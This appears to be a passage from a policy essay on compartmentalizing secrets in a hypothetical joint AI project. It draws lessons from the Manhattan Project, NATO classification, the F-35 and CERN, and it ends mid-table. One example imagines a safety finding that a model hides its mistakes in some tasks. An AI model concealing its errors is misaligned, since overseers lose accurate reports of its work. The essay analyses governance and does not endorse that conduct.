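The rule for research was a form of need-to-know. A British physicist working on the bomb's explosives could expect the same data on explosives as an American colleague, but neither had a claim to data on reactors. Nationality mattered far more in the rule for plants. Groves could ask whether telling the British something would speed up the bomb, and since they were not building any plants in America, the answer was usually no. Groves's biographer Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, quotes his own account of how Groves used the phrase about ad hoc arrangements to control what the British learned.

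The first British representatives reached Los Alamos in December 1943. The laboratory put them in its existing teams, which in effect became compartments of mixed nationality. There had been some doubt about whether the British would instead work as a separate group under their leader, James Chadwick, on problems he chose. *Manhattan District History*, the official account by Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), lists seven experimental physicists, five theoretical physicists, five explosives specialists and two electronics experts, spread over nearly all the divisions. Some ran groups of their own. Los Alamos National Laboratory names three, including Otto Frisch, who led the Critical Assemblies group.

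The British stayed almost completely outside Hanford, apart from one visit by Chadwick. Canada had its own laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River, but Groves more or less excluded the Canadians from American information.

Conant had warned that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that the same people often did both. He was right, and restricting access by nationality did not fully keep the two apart. Los Alamos was designing a plutonium bomb, so the British scientists there learned a great deal about plutonium even though they could not visit the plant that made it. The restriction probably better protected practical knowledge of how to build and run Hanford's reactors, because bomb designers did not need it.

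A joint AI project could draw a similar line between research on training methods and the operation of data centres, but it would have the same trouble with engineers whose work crosses the line. It would also need terms that last. As Brown notes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, the Quebec arrangements did not survive the end of the war, and the United States soon shut out even the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

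### The Los Alamos colloquium

Los Alamos was the most secret part of the project, but its scientists could talk to one another more freely than people at the other sites. Many of them had already done war research in divided laboratories and strongly opposed working that way again. They also argued that nobody could list in advance what each person would need to know. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve unpredictable problems together, and the bomb had to be ready by the time the plants had produced enough material for it.

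The Army agreed to allow free communication inside the laboratory in return for much tighter control over contact with the outside. This was one reason for choosing an isolated mesa, and fences, guards and mail censorship added to the isolation. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, took responsibility for security, with advice from an intelligence officer. This arrangement guaranteed that the military would not control what the scientists told each other.

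In June 1943 Oppenheimer issued a memo limiting who could have what information. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes it as a middle ground between Groves's compartments and the complete exchange that most of the scientists wanted. Only "staff members", not machinists or clerks, could attend the laboratory's weekly colloquium on the technical work as a whole. Staff members had a scientific degree or equivalent training and could be expected to contribute or learn something.

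Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the colloquium was the hardest of the laboratory's meetings to justify on narrow technical grounds, because divisions and groups already had their own seminars and reports. It also seemed the most dangerous for security, because anyone who went regularly would have a generally complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress.

The scientists defended the meeting for that reason. They thought a shared picture sustained the sense of common effort and responsibility, and that withholding essential scientific information would defeat the meeting's purpose. Speakers did leave out some matters of little scientific interest but great military value, and sometimes gave a result without the numbers. A joint project could likewise tell all 300 staff what a new training technique does but leave out the settings that make it work. It would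 have to accept that a good engineer can sometimes work them out from the explanation.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

The most serious documented risk of dividing knowledge at Oak Ridge was an accidental nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons on average, and each can split another nucleus. In a small amount of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to continue, but with enough uranium in one place, it sustains itself. Water reduces the amount needed because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones do. A tank of uranium dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction with far less uranium than a bomb requires. The radiation could kill people standing nearby, although the reaction would not destroy a city.

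Physicists at Los Alamos and Chicago knew this well, but the people handling uranium at Oak Ridge did not. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how they found out. His account is one man's recollection, told to entertain, but the order of events is clear.

Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and see what was wrong. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos, but Segrè insisted and eventually went. There he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution and asked whether they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said they did and asked why not, Segrè suggested that it might explode.

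The Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much purified material. But they did not know that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. By Feynman's account, uranium in solution might need as little as a hundredth as much.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another on the far side of the same wall, which neutrons could pass through.

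The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman thought people could not follow such rules reliably unless they understood them. Oppenheimer had told him what to say if he met resistance, so he told the colonel that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

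The plant could fix the problem fairly simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to its solutions and spacing the boxes further apart. The explanation mattered more than the remedy, because Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning its plants. When Feynman returned some months later to review a new design, the engineers had already arranged it so that no single stuck valve would let uranium build up. He pointed at a symbol on the blueprint, mainly to find out whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it stuck. They traced the pipes and found that he had hit on a mistake.

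Under Groves's system, project leaders could apply to him or his district engineer for special permission to get information across a boundary. But the staff at Oak Ridge had no reason to apply because they did not know about the danger, and neither did the officers who decided what they needed to know. Segrè found the danger only because he had come about something else. A joint AI project that withheld its safety findings from the teams running its models could leave those teams in a similar position.

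### Delay and efficiency

The physicist Leo Szilard, the best-known critic of the compartments, told a congressional committee after the war that they had delayed the project by eighteen months. He said scientists had failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the two facts they needed to combine were in different compartments.

Szilard's estimate that compartments caused an eighteen-month delay is hard to check. If they did, most of the delay came before Groves took over in September 1942. The uranium programme had already adopted strict compartments in June 1940, under a civilian research committee. When Groves arrived, the programme's leaders already knew that they might be able to separate enough uranium-235 and were planning to do it.

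Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people more efficient, because they worked on their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity about other people's. Neither Groves nor Szilard was a neutral witness. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that Conant had warned him from the start that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. In July 1945, when Szilard was circulating a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves was looking for ways to take action against him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

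Los Alamos's own records are better evidence of the harm done by dividing knowledge. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory, Arthur Compton, agreed on what information the two laboratories could share. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and excluded information about reactors, weapon design and detailed production schedules. Only three people at Los Alamos were to know when large amounts of bomb material would arrive, and the estimates they received that summer were vague and contradictory. The laboratory's governing board complained that the laboratory could not plan its work and would be delayed unnecessarily. In November Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit Oak Ridge. A review committee had noticed that Los Alamos learned of one possible bomb material, a compound of uranium and hydrogen, more or less by accident.

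This evidence doesn't measure the delay in months, but it does show that Groves's own rules caused delays that had little to do with curiosity. After the war, the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but he still thought it had wasted talent and precious time. In December 1942, Compton suggested having more "responsible persons" whom the compartments did not bind. That would have kept most of the boundaries while giving several people, not only Groves, the chance to notice when two teams needed each other.

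Feynman also described a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. The Army had told them nothing about what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the purpose of the work, the group finished nine problems in three months, nine times its earlier rate. The soldiers started working at night without supervision and invented better methods.

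Telling the soldiers what the calculation was for cannot account for all of the increase. Feynman had also replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and the soldiers learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, some of the new methods depended on that knowledge.

Groves's view is easier to accept for some jobs than for others. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. Someone welding pipes to a blueprint may work just as well without knowing what will flow through them, but someone looking for a faster way to do a calculation often needs to know what it is for. In a joint AI project, far more of the 300 technical staff would do the second kind of work.

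### Who spied, and what would have stopped them

At least three people at Los Alamos passed important secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, came with the British scientists. Theodore Hall was a young American physicist whom the US government never prosecuted. David Greenglass was an American army sergeant who worked as a machinist.

| Spy | Nationality | Access | Stopped by a bar on foreigners? | Limited by stricter need-to-know? |
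|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | British, born in Germany | Theory of the plutonium bomb, and the laboratory's wider work | Yes | Partly |
| Hall | American | Experiments for the plutonium bomb | No | Partly |
| Greenglass | American | Parts he helped to make, and workshop talk | No | Very little |

A bar on foreigners would have stopped Fuchs, the most important of the three spies, but not the other two. It would also have kept all nineteen British specialists out of Los Alamos. Wellerstein observes that Conant's worry about letting in the British proved correct in Fuchs's case, but that the British scientists, including Fuchs, made major contributions to the bomb. Soviet physicists would still have had Hall's information, but not Fuchs's fuller account to compare it with. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, was also working for Soviet intelligence.

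None of these spies was a Soviet citizen, so a rule barring Soviet nationals would not have excluded any of them. They helped the Soviet Union out of political sympathy, which their nationality did not reveal.

Groves's security staff investigated people of foreign origin more closely, especially those who had recently come from countries under Axis control, and then weighed the risk against what each person could contribute. For the British scientists, however, Groves relied largely on Britain's own vetting. Excluding people by country of birth would have kept out Fuchs, who was German, but also Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division, and the Italian-born Segrè, who noticed the danger at Oak Ridge.

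Screening people by their political contacts would have come closer to the spies' real motives, but it would have excluded the laboratory's director, Oppenheimer. He had given money to causes supported by the Communist Party, and his wife and brother were former members. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. The officer proposed replacing him as one option, but preferred to warn him and assign him bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month because he considered him essential. Groves later acknowledged that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared Oppenheimer.

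Fuchs's case is the best evidence for dividing knowledge by task. Before he moved to Los Alamos in 1944, he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion and was already passing information to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he did not yet know about the design of the plutonium bomb, the use of plutonium in weapons or the reactors at Hanford. He learned about all three at Los Alamos, which gave him far more to pass on even though his nationality and loyalties had not changed.

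Even a much stricter rule at Los Alamos would not have protected the bomb design from Fuchs and Hall. The plutonium bomb worked by *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until a chain reaction starts. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion and Hall on experiments with it, so both men needed to know about it. Closing the colloquium would have kept some other information from them, but the laboratory would have lost the solutions that people from different divisions worked out together. The existing rule already excluded Greenglass from the colloquium and kept most of the laboratory's science from him, but he passed on what he could learn about the parts in his workshop.

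The compartments also did little to reveal the spies. Feynman lived in the same dormitory as Fuchs, considered him a friend and borrowed his car without suspecting anything. The project's security service learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in late summer 1945, after the war had ended. But at Berkeley and Chicago, it and the FBI uncovered several Soviet contacts during the war. They traced the Berkeley contacts through American Communists to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco.

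The laboratories dismissed the people they suspected, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. It called up one man dismissed from Chicago, a reserve officer, and sent him to northern Canada. He had secret papers in his baggage, so the Army confiscated them and transferred him to the Pacific. Groves could do this because the suspects were under American authority. A joint AI project would have no comparable authority over an engineer from state B.

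## Need-to-know rules in military alliances

People from different countries have handled NATO's secrets since it was founded in 1949. Like a joint AI project, NATO cannot draft or arrest those it suspects. Its 32 member states share war plans, intelligence and some nuclear information in multinational headquarters, but each keeps a great deal from the others. The main rules are in a 2002 policy, *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (C-M(2002)49). They set layers of requirements, and an officer must meet all of them before reading a document.

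### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Whoever writes a NATO document classifies it by the damage a leak would do. The levels run from NATO RESTRICTED, where a leak would harm NATO's interests, through NATO CONFIDENTIAL and NATO SECRET to COSMIC TOP SECRET, where the damage would be exceptionally grave. The level determines what kind of safe or network the document needs, but not which of the thousands of people with access to them may read it.

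Readers also need a personal security clearance for information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. Their own government investigates them and grants the clearance, and the other members accept its decision. Germany, for example, clears German officers to read NATO secrets.

Need-to-know is a requirement in addition to clearance, so a general who buys fuel has no right to see a submarine's patrol plan, however high his clearance. An officer's superiors usually decide what his job requires him to know, and in a mixed headquarters they come from several countries. That makes it harder for one state to use need-to-know as a pretext for shutting out foreigners, as British officials suspected the Americans of doing in the Manhattan Project.

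### The originator's control

The state or body that produced a piece of information, its *originator*, keeps some control after sharing it. Other members may not lower its classification or release it outside NATO without the originator's consent. American agencies have a stricter marking for their own intelligence, ORCON (originator controlled), which requires recipients to ask the originating agency before sharing the information with anyone the agency has not already approved.

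Originators can also limit release to a named group. NATO (2002) gives two examples in its rules for unclassified information. "Releasable to OSCE" opens a document to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, many of whose members are outside NATO. "EF 2000 Project ONLY" restricts commercial information to people working on the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together. The Eurofighter marking is close to what a joint AI project might want, since it restricts access by project rather than by nationality.

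Originator control encourages states to share secrets, because they can give one to an ally and keep some control over who receives it next. It also gives the originating state leverage over its allies. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and press reports said it had also told Britain not to pass on American material. Britain had the material and wanted to help Ukraine, but it relied on the United States for much more intelligence in the future.

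### NOFORN and REL TO

American officials add nationality markings to these layers. NOFORN bars release to foreign governments, international organisations, coalition partners and immigrants who are not citizens, unless an official with authority over foreign disclosure approves. REL TO, short for "releasable to", allows release to US citizens and nationals of the listed countries. For example, "REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL" covers the Five Eyes.

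These markings define nationality differently from the export rules. The Pentagon's guidance *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* bars green-card holders from NOFORN material, although US deemed-export rules exempt them. Dual citizens can qualify under certain conditions if one of their citizenships is American. If state A used the same rule, the engineer from C could not read A's most restricted files while she was a permanent resident. She could become eligible after naturalising, even if she kept C's passport.

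DoD also tells officials to consider REL TO before they use NOFORN, but in practice many do not. Byman (2025) argues that the American release system favours security over sharing and often defaults to NOFORN, even when the information would not expose highly sensitive sources or methods. This is partly because officials rarely suffer for marking a harmless report NOFORN but may face an investigation if they release the wrong paragraph to an ally.

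Authors mark each paragraph separately, and the document takes the most restrictive of those markings. A single NOFORN paragraph therefore keeps foreigners from reading any of the report until somebody prepares a version without it.

### One report in a mixed headquarters

Suppose an American intelligence officer writes a report on a new enemy air-defence missile for a NATO headquarters. Fifteen of its 20 paragraphs can go to all NATO members, and three can go only to the Five Eyes. The other two could reveal an American source, so the officer marks them NOFORN and prepares two shorter versions of the report for everyone else. Everyone in this table holds a Secret clearance.

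| Reader | Full report (20 paragraphs) | Five Eyes version (18) | NATO version (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American air planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British air planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian air planner with a US green card | No | Yes | Yes |
| German air planner | No | No | Yes |
| American fuel officer | No | No | No |

The fuel officer meets the nationality requirement but has no need to know. The Canadian gets the Five Eyes version because she is a Canadian citizen, and her green card makes no difference.

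Who may know that the full report exists is a separate matter. The full report stays on an American network that the German cannot log into, so he cannot come across its title in a search. If the officer numbers the paragraphs of the NATO version from 1 to 15, the German cannot tell that five more exist. If she leaves visible gaps, he knows to ask about them, but he also learns that the Americans are withholding something.

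This could get people killed. Suppose one of the NOFORN paragraphs gives the missile's new location. The German plans a flight past it, and the American at the next desk knows the danger but is not allowed to tell him. She can ask the originator to release a short warning that gives the location without the source. American agencies often write such a version in advance and call it a *tear line*, because it used to appear below a line where the reader could tear the page.

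A joint AI project could use tear lines for many safety findings. For example, it could tell every team that a model sometimes hides its mistakes in a certain kind of task, but give the full method for provoking the behaviour only to the people fixing it. However, somebody who knows the whole finding has to realise which other teams need the warning, which the officers who controlled the information at Oak Ridge failed to do.

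### American nuclear secrets inside NATO

NATO has stricter rules for ATOMAL, its marking for nuclear information from the United States. They come from a 1964 treaty, the *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for Co-operation*, which is available on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv. Joining NATO does not automatically make a country a party to this agreement. Finland joined the alliance in April 2023 and ratified the agreement in June 2024, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

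Under the agreement, the United States decides what to share. It can give allies information about the effects of nuclear explosions, the capabilities of potential enemies, and what their aircraft need in order to carry American weapons. It can also share information about the weapons' safety features and what a recovery team would need after an accident. It does not transfer weapons or their parts, or share information on naval reactors. An ally can therefore learn how to carry a bomb safely without getting everything it would need to build one.

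Inside NATO's own bodies, cleared nationals of any member state may read ATOMAL information if their responsibilities require it. When the United States gives the information to a member state, only that state's own nationals may read it. A Belgian working at NATO headquarters could therefore read something that she could not read if she worked for the Dutch defence ministry. A joint AI project could apply the broader rule on its own premises and the narrower rule to any copies it sent to member states.

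The United States can add further limits on who sees a document, and it keeps close track of the paper:

- Nobody may copy, translate or take extracts from a Secret or Top Secret document without American approval, except in an emergency.
- Notes of a conversation or a visual demonstration carry the same marking and controls as a written document.
- By 31 March each year, recipients report which documents they received and who got them, and certify that they have physically counted them. They have to explain any that are missing.
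- NATO inspects every recipient at least once a year and sends the United States a copy of the findings. American security teams may also visit.

This system suits material that a few people store in a few places, as the project might store its weights. A yearly count would be far too slow for digital files, but the project could log every copy automatically. The system works less well for training code, because engineers remember much of it.

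For decades, outsiders could not read these rules either. A US government record of the 1964 *Agreement* shows that NATO declassified the security annex in 1998 and the technical annex, which lists the types of information, in 2000. A joint AI project would do better to publish its access rules, because otherwise legislators and the public in member states could not tell whether one state had reserved the most important material for itself.

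### What withholding costs, and what sharing costs

Coalition forces have often kept national secrets apart by building separate computer networks. In Afghanistan, more than 40 countries contributed to the NATO-led force, and the larger ones brought their own secret networks. Officers could have several computers on one desk, and information had to be moved between them by hand. In 2010 the force began connecting the national systems through the Afghanistan Mission Network so that commanders could share information such as reports of roadside bombs and requests for medical evacuation.

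The countries kept their own networks for information they would not release, but everyday work moved to the shared network. An officer who wrote a routine report there no longer needed a separate decision to let each ally read it. A joint AI project would also have to choose where people work by default. If engineers from A write their notes in an A-only workspace and release them later, much harmless material will never be released, because releasing it is extra work.

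Even very close allies run into this problem. In *Beyond NOFORN* (2022), Corbett and Danoy recommend removing the NOFORN restriction entirely for Five Eyes representatives who work in American intelligence agencies. Corbett, a British air vice-marshal, had been a deputy director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Under their proposal, a British officer's access would depend more on his post than on his nationality, and British officers outside those agencies would still face the restriction.

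Information can also fail to reach colleagues from the same country. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the official US inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, describes how the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa. In March it learned that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The US government put the two men on its watchlist only in late August 2001, about three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

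When the search for Mihdhar finally began, an FBI agent in New York who was investigating an earlier al-Qaeda attack asked to join it. An FBI analyst told him that rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations prohibited this. The commission found that the people involved had misunderstood the rules, and that he could have helped. People who are unsure what they may share tend to share nothing, so complicated restrictions can block more than intended.

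The commission wanted agencies to write reports in their most shareable form and let officials elsewhere search for them. Officials could then request the details, but would receive them only if they needed to know, and each request would be recorded. Some officials would therefore know that a secret existed without knowing its contents. In a joint AI project, an engineer from B might find an entry recording that a test of the current model had failed, and apply to see the test.

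Wider sharing also carries risks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 American diplomatic cables copied from a secret military network. The State Department had put them there as part of the push for sharing after 2001. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard who had posted secret documents, some marked NOFORN, in an online chat group. Both leakers were American, so no nationality marking would have stopped them.

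These leaks are weaker evidence against openness in a small project. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network that Manning copied from. If each of 500,000 readers had a one-in-a-million chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%, compared with 0.03% for 300 equally reliable readers. The project's risk would be higher than that, because foreign intelligence services would put far more pressure on its staff than on the average soldier, but much of the danger in the American system comes from the number of people with access.

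### The F-35's source code

The F-35 combat aircraft is a closer parallel to a joint AI project, because the allies paid to develop it together. Britain, the largest foreign partner, contributed about $2 billion. It wanted "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate, maintain and upgrade its aircraft without asking the United States each time. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister responsible for buying military equipment, told US senators that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the necessary technology.

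In May of that year, President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that they had agreed on the principle of British operational sovereignty. But in November 2009 Reuters reported that the United States would keep the aircraft's source code from every partner, including Britain. An American facility would write the software and distribute the upgrades. Britain and Australia later worked in a joint laboratory at an air base in Florida, where their staff prepare the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. The staff can change this threat data but cannot change the software itself.

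Britain bought the aircraft anyway. This suggests partners will accept a national compartment around the most valuable code if they get a useful product and trust the state that holds it. Britain and the other partners also had few alternatives, since no European company was selling a comparable stealth aircraft, but in the three-state project, C might have its own AI programme to go back to.

The restriction proved useful to the United States in 2019, when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. Turkey had helped develop the aircraft and made parts for it. The United States could stop deliveries and find other suppliers, and it did not have to worry about the source code because Turkey had never had it. If a joint AI project let everyone read its training code and later expelled state C, C's 90 engineers would take home whatever they remembered.

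The remaining partners have found it harder to maintain trust. In March 2025 several European politicians worried that the United States could disable their F-35s remotely or withhold updates. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". Partners without the source code cannot independently confirm this, and they would depend on American updates even if it were true. A joint AI project that reserved its training code for state A would leave B and C in much the same position with the finished model.

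### The AUKUS exemption

In the 2021 AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other military technology with it. American arms-export rules hindered this work because even close allies needed a licence for many routine transfers. The State Department created an exemption in 2024 and finalized it, with changes, in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

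The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* allows transfers without a licence between US persons, government bodies and "Authorized Users" that meet the conditions. Authorized Users are mainly British and Australian companies and institutions that the governments have vetted and enrolled. The exemption excludes listed technologies that are especially sensitive, and it applies only to transfers to or within the United States, Britain and Australia.

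British citizenship alone therefore does not qualify someone for the exemption. A British engineer at an enrolled company in Bristol can receive American design data without a separate licence, but the exemption would not cover her if she took a job with a French company in Toulouse. It also does not seem to cover a British citizen hired directly by an American company, since she is neither a US person nor an Authorized User. The employee rules in section 126.18 of the ITAR apply to workers of other nationalities at the Bristol company.

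Under the AUKUS exemption, governments approve an organisation once and let it manage its own staff within agreed rules. A joint AI project could ask its member states to enrol it in the same way, so that its teams would not need a licence for each transfer between them. But the exemption came about three years after the pact was announced, even though AUKUS had only three members, all in the Five Eyes.

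### What alliances assume

These rules work as well as they do because the members of an alliance mainly fear the same outsiders. NATO's inspections are meant to catch carelessness with documents, and would be much less useful against a member secretly copying them for its own purposes. Even the closest allies may trust one another less than they did. *Australia and the upending of US intelligence* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes a "seismic shift" in how the United States treats its historic allies. A project that included the United States and China would begin without a common enemy, unless its members came to see uncontrolled AI as one.

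Alliances also rely on home states to vouch for their people. In 2008 Estonia arrested Herman Simm, a former head of security at its defence ministry, who had spied for Russia for more than a decade. His work had included issuing clearances and protecting NATO secrets in Estonia, so NATO's other members were trusting Simm when they trusted Estonia's judgement. Estonia was a victim of his spying, so it prosecuted him and helped its allies work out the damage. If C had placed an agent in a joint AI project, it would instead have a strong reason to hide what the agent took.

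Need-to-know rules also assume that most secrets belong to one state before it shares them, which isn't true of a jointly made model. The American officer could remove two paragraphs from her report because she knew where they came from, but no engineer can sort a trained model's weights by contributor. If A supplies the first version of the training code, B the data and C the method for the last stage of training, each contribution influences weights throughout the network.

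Copying the alliance rules unchanged could give one state control of the whole model. In the ATOMAL system, an extract from an American document keeps the American restrictions. An ally that makes a discovery because it had the information must also let the United States use the discovery for defence without charge. If A applied these rules to its original training code, it could claim control over every improvement that B's and C's engineers made to the code, and perhaps over the model as well.

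The project could instead count as the originator of everything its staff make. NATO does something similar with documents its own staff write. The members would still have to decide how the project consents to releasing a result. Suppose each state independently approves 80% of requests. If all three must agree, the project releases about 51% of them, and with ten members it would release only 11%. If two votes out of three are enough, it releases about 90%, but B and C could then release work by A's engineers over A's objection.

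## CERN's openness, and how far proposals for a "CERN for AI" follow it

NATO's rules help states share secrets they already have. The twelve European governments that founded CERN in the 1950s mostly avoided the problem of sharing secrets by choosing a subject with few of them. CERN runs particle accelerators, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light so that physicists can study what matter is made of. About 17,000 people of more than 110 nationalities take part, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

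### What CERN makes public

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), limits the organisation to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work. Under Article II, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The two rules are linked, because a laboratory that did military work would soon have results its members wanted to keep secret.

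Under the Convention, member states must make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them, but Article III lets a state withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. A government with a secret reactor programme could therefore join without revealing anything about it.

Article VI forbids CERN's staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. A joint AI project could adopt the same rule to protect engineers from pressure by their home states, but would have few ways to enforce it. The article does not cover most researchers at CERN, because they are visitors employed by universities and institutes.

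CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), has four main experiments, each run by a collaboration of many institutes. Under the policy CERN (2020) announced, the collaborations release the data that physicists need for their own studies about five years after collecting it, and aim to have released all of it by the time an experiment closes. For the first few years, a collaboration's own members therefore have the data largely to themselves. CERN also provides the software for analysing the data, but the collaborations may release only small samples of the raw detector readings.

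CERN's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, keep unfinished results from each other so that each can serve as an independent check. In July 2012, they announced on the same day, from separate data, that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson. Each experiment is in effect a compartment with thousands of members from dozens of countries, and it keeps its results confidential only until it publishes them.

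A physicist's role in CERN's experiments depends little on their nationality or on whether the country where they work is a member state. Stéphane Willocq, the incoming head of the ATLAS experiment in 2024, worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024), and the United States is not a CERN member state.

### Why physics could afford it

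A government that downloaded all the collision data the LHC has recorded could not use it to build a weapon or another LHC. The accelerator is in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long and has more than a thousand large superconducting magnets, so even someone with all the drawings would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets. Although an AI project's data centres are also hard to copy, its weights are easy to copy.

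Physicists also have a strong reason to publish, because that is how they get credit for a discovery. ATLAS and CMS published a joint paper in 2015 with more than 5,000 authors. An AI developer often gains more by keeping a good training method from its competitors than by publishing it.

Leaks therefore matter much less at CERN than they would in a joint AI project, where one leak of the weights could give another state the whole model. At the illustrative rate of one leak per thousand people a year, CERN's community of 17,000 would have about 17 leaks annually. Usually, a result would come out early and somebody would lose the credit for it.

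### The break with Russia and Belarus

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested CERN's openness. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN at the time. Within two weeks the CERN Council, in which the member states vote, suspended Russia's observer status. In June it declared that it intended to end the cooperation agreement with Russia when the agreement expired, and it confirmed the decision in December 2023. Ties with Belarusian institutions ended on 27 June 2024 and those with Russian institutions on 30 November.

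The Council distinguished between institutions and people. CERN (2023) announced that it would continue relations with scientists of Russian or Belarusian nationality who had other affiliations.

| Scientist | Could they work with CERN after November 2024? |
|---|---|
| Russian citizen at an institute in Moscow | No |
| The same person after moving to a German university | Yes, if they met CERN's usual conditions |
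| Polish citizen at an institute in Moscow | No |
| Russian citizen at JINR, already working with CERN | Yes, on existing projects |
| Russian citizen at JINR, new to CERN | No |

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is an international organisation in Dubna, north of Moscow. It has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, which the CERN Council decided in June 2024 to keep. Critics objected that JINR was international mainly in name. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, told Physics Today that nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia. She also said it worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for obtaining, or trying to obtain, items for the Russian military. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes JINR's own peace clause, under which its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes".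 The clause does not cover what JINR's partners do in their other laboratories.

CERN thus used something close to the employer test from the discussion of nationality. About 90 scientists kept their places by finding posts in Europe or the United States. Their nationality had not changed, and many presumably still had relatives in Russia, so the rule would have been a poor defence against coercion. But the Council was responding to a war, not trying to stop leaks, and it could punish Russian institutions without treating every Russian physicist as an agent of the state.

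In practice, the distinction between institutions and people was less clear, because many of the scientists who lost their affiliation also lost the right to live near Geneva. Under CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, they had to return their Swiss or French residence cards to the authorities as soon as their contracts ended, whatever the printed expiry date. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. blue News (2024) reported that fewer than 350 scientists were still affiliated with a Russian institute on the eve of the deadline, and that most of them lived elsewhere.

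CERN also had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million for upgrades. Colleagues spent much of the notice period learning to do the work of those who were leaving. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), holders of existing passes could keep working until the last day, so some had access for more than two and a half years after the invasion. This was considerate, and it did CERN little harm because the results would be public anyway. A joint AI project that had fallen out with state C could hardly let C's engineers keep reading the training code for that long.

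The effect of a rule like CERN's would also depend on who employs the staff, though this may seem less important when the project starts. The rule would remove all 90 of C's citizens if C's institutes had lent them to the project, but none of them if the project had hired all 300 staff directly.

### Two security tiers for a European project

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for Europe to pool its AI resources as it did for physics with CERN. The comparison is about money, computers and talent more than publication, and the most detailed plans for a "CERN for AI" are much less open than CERN.

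*CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues in 2024 for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, sets out one such plan. The project would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years, assuming 3,000 staff. The paper proposes openness "where responsible", and so divides the research into two security tiers. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI*, published the following year, adds rules for partners and member states.

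| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
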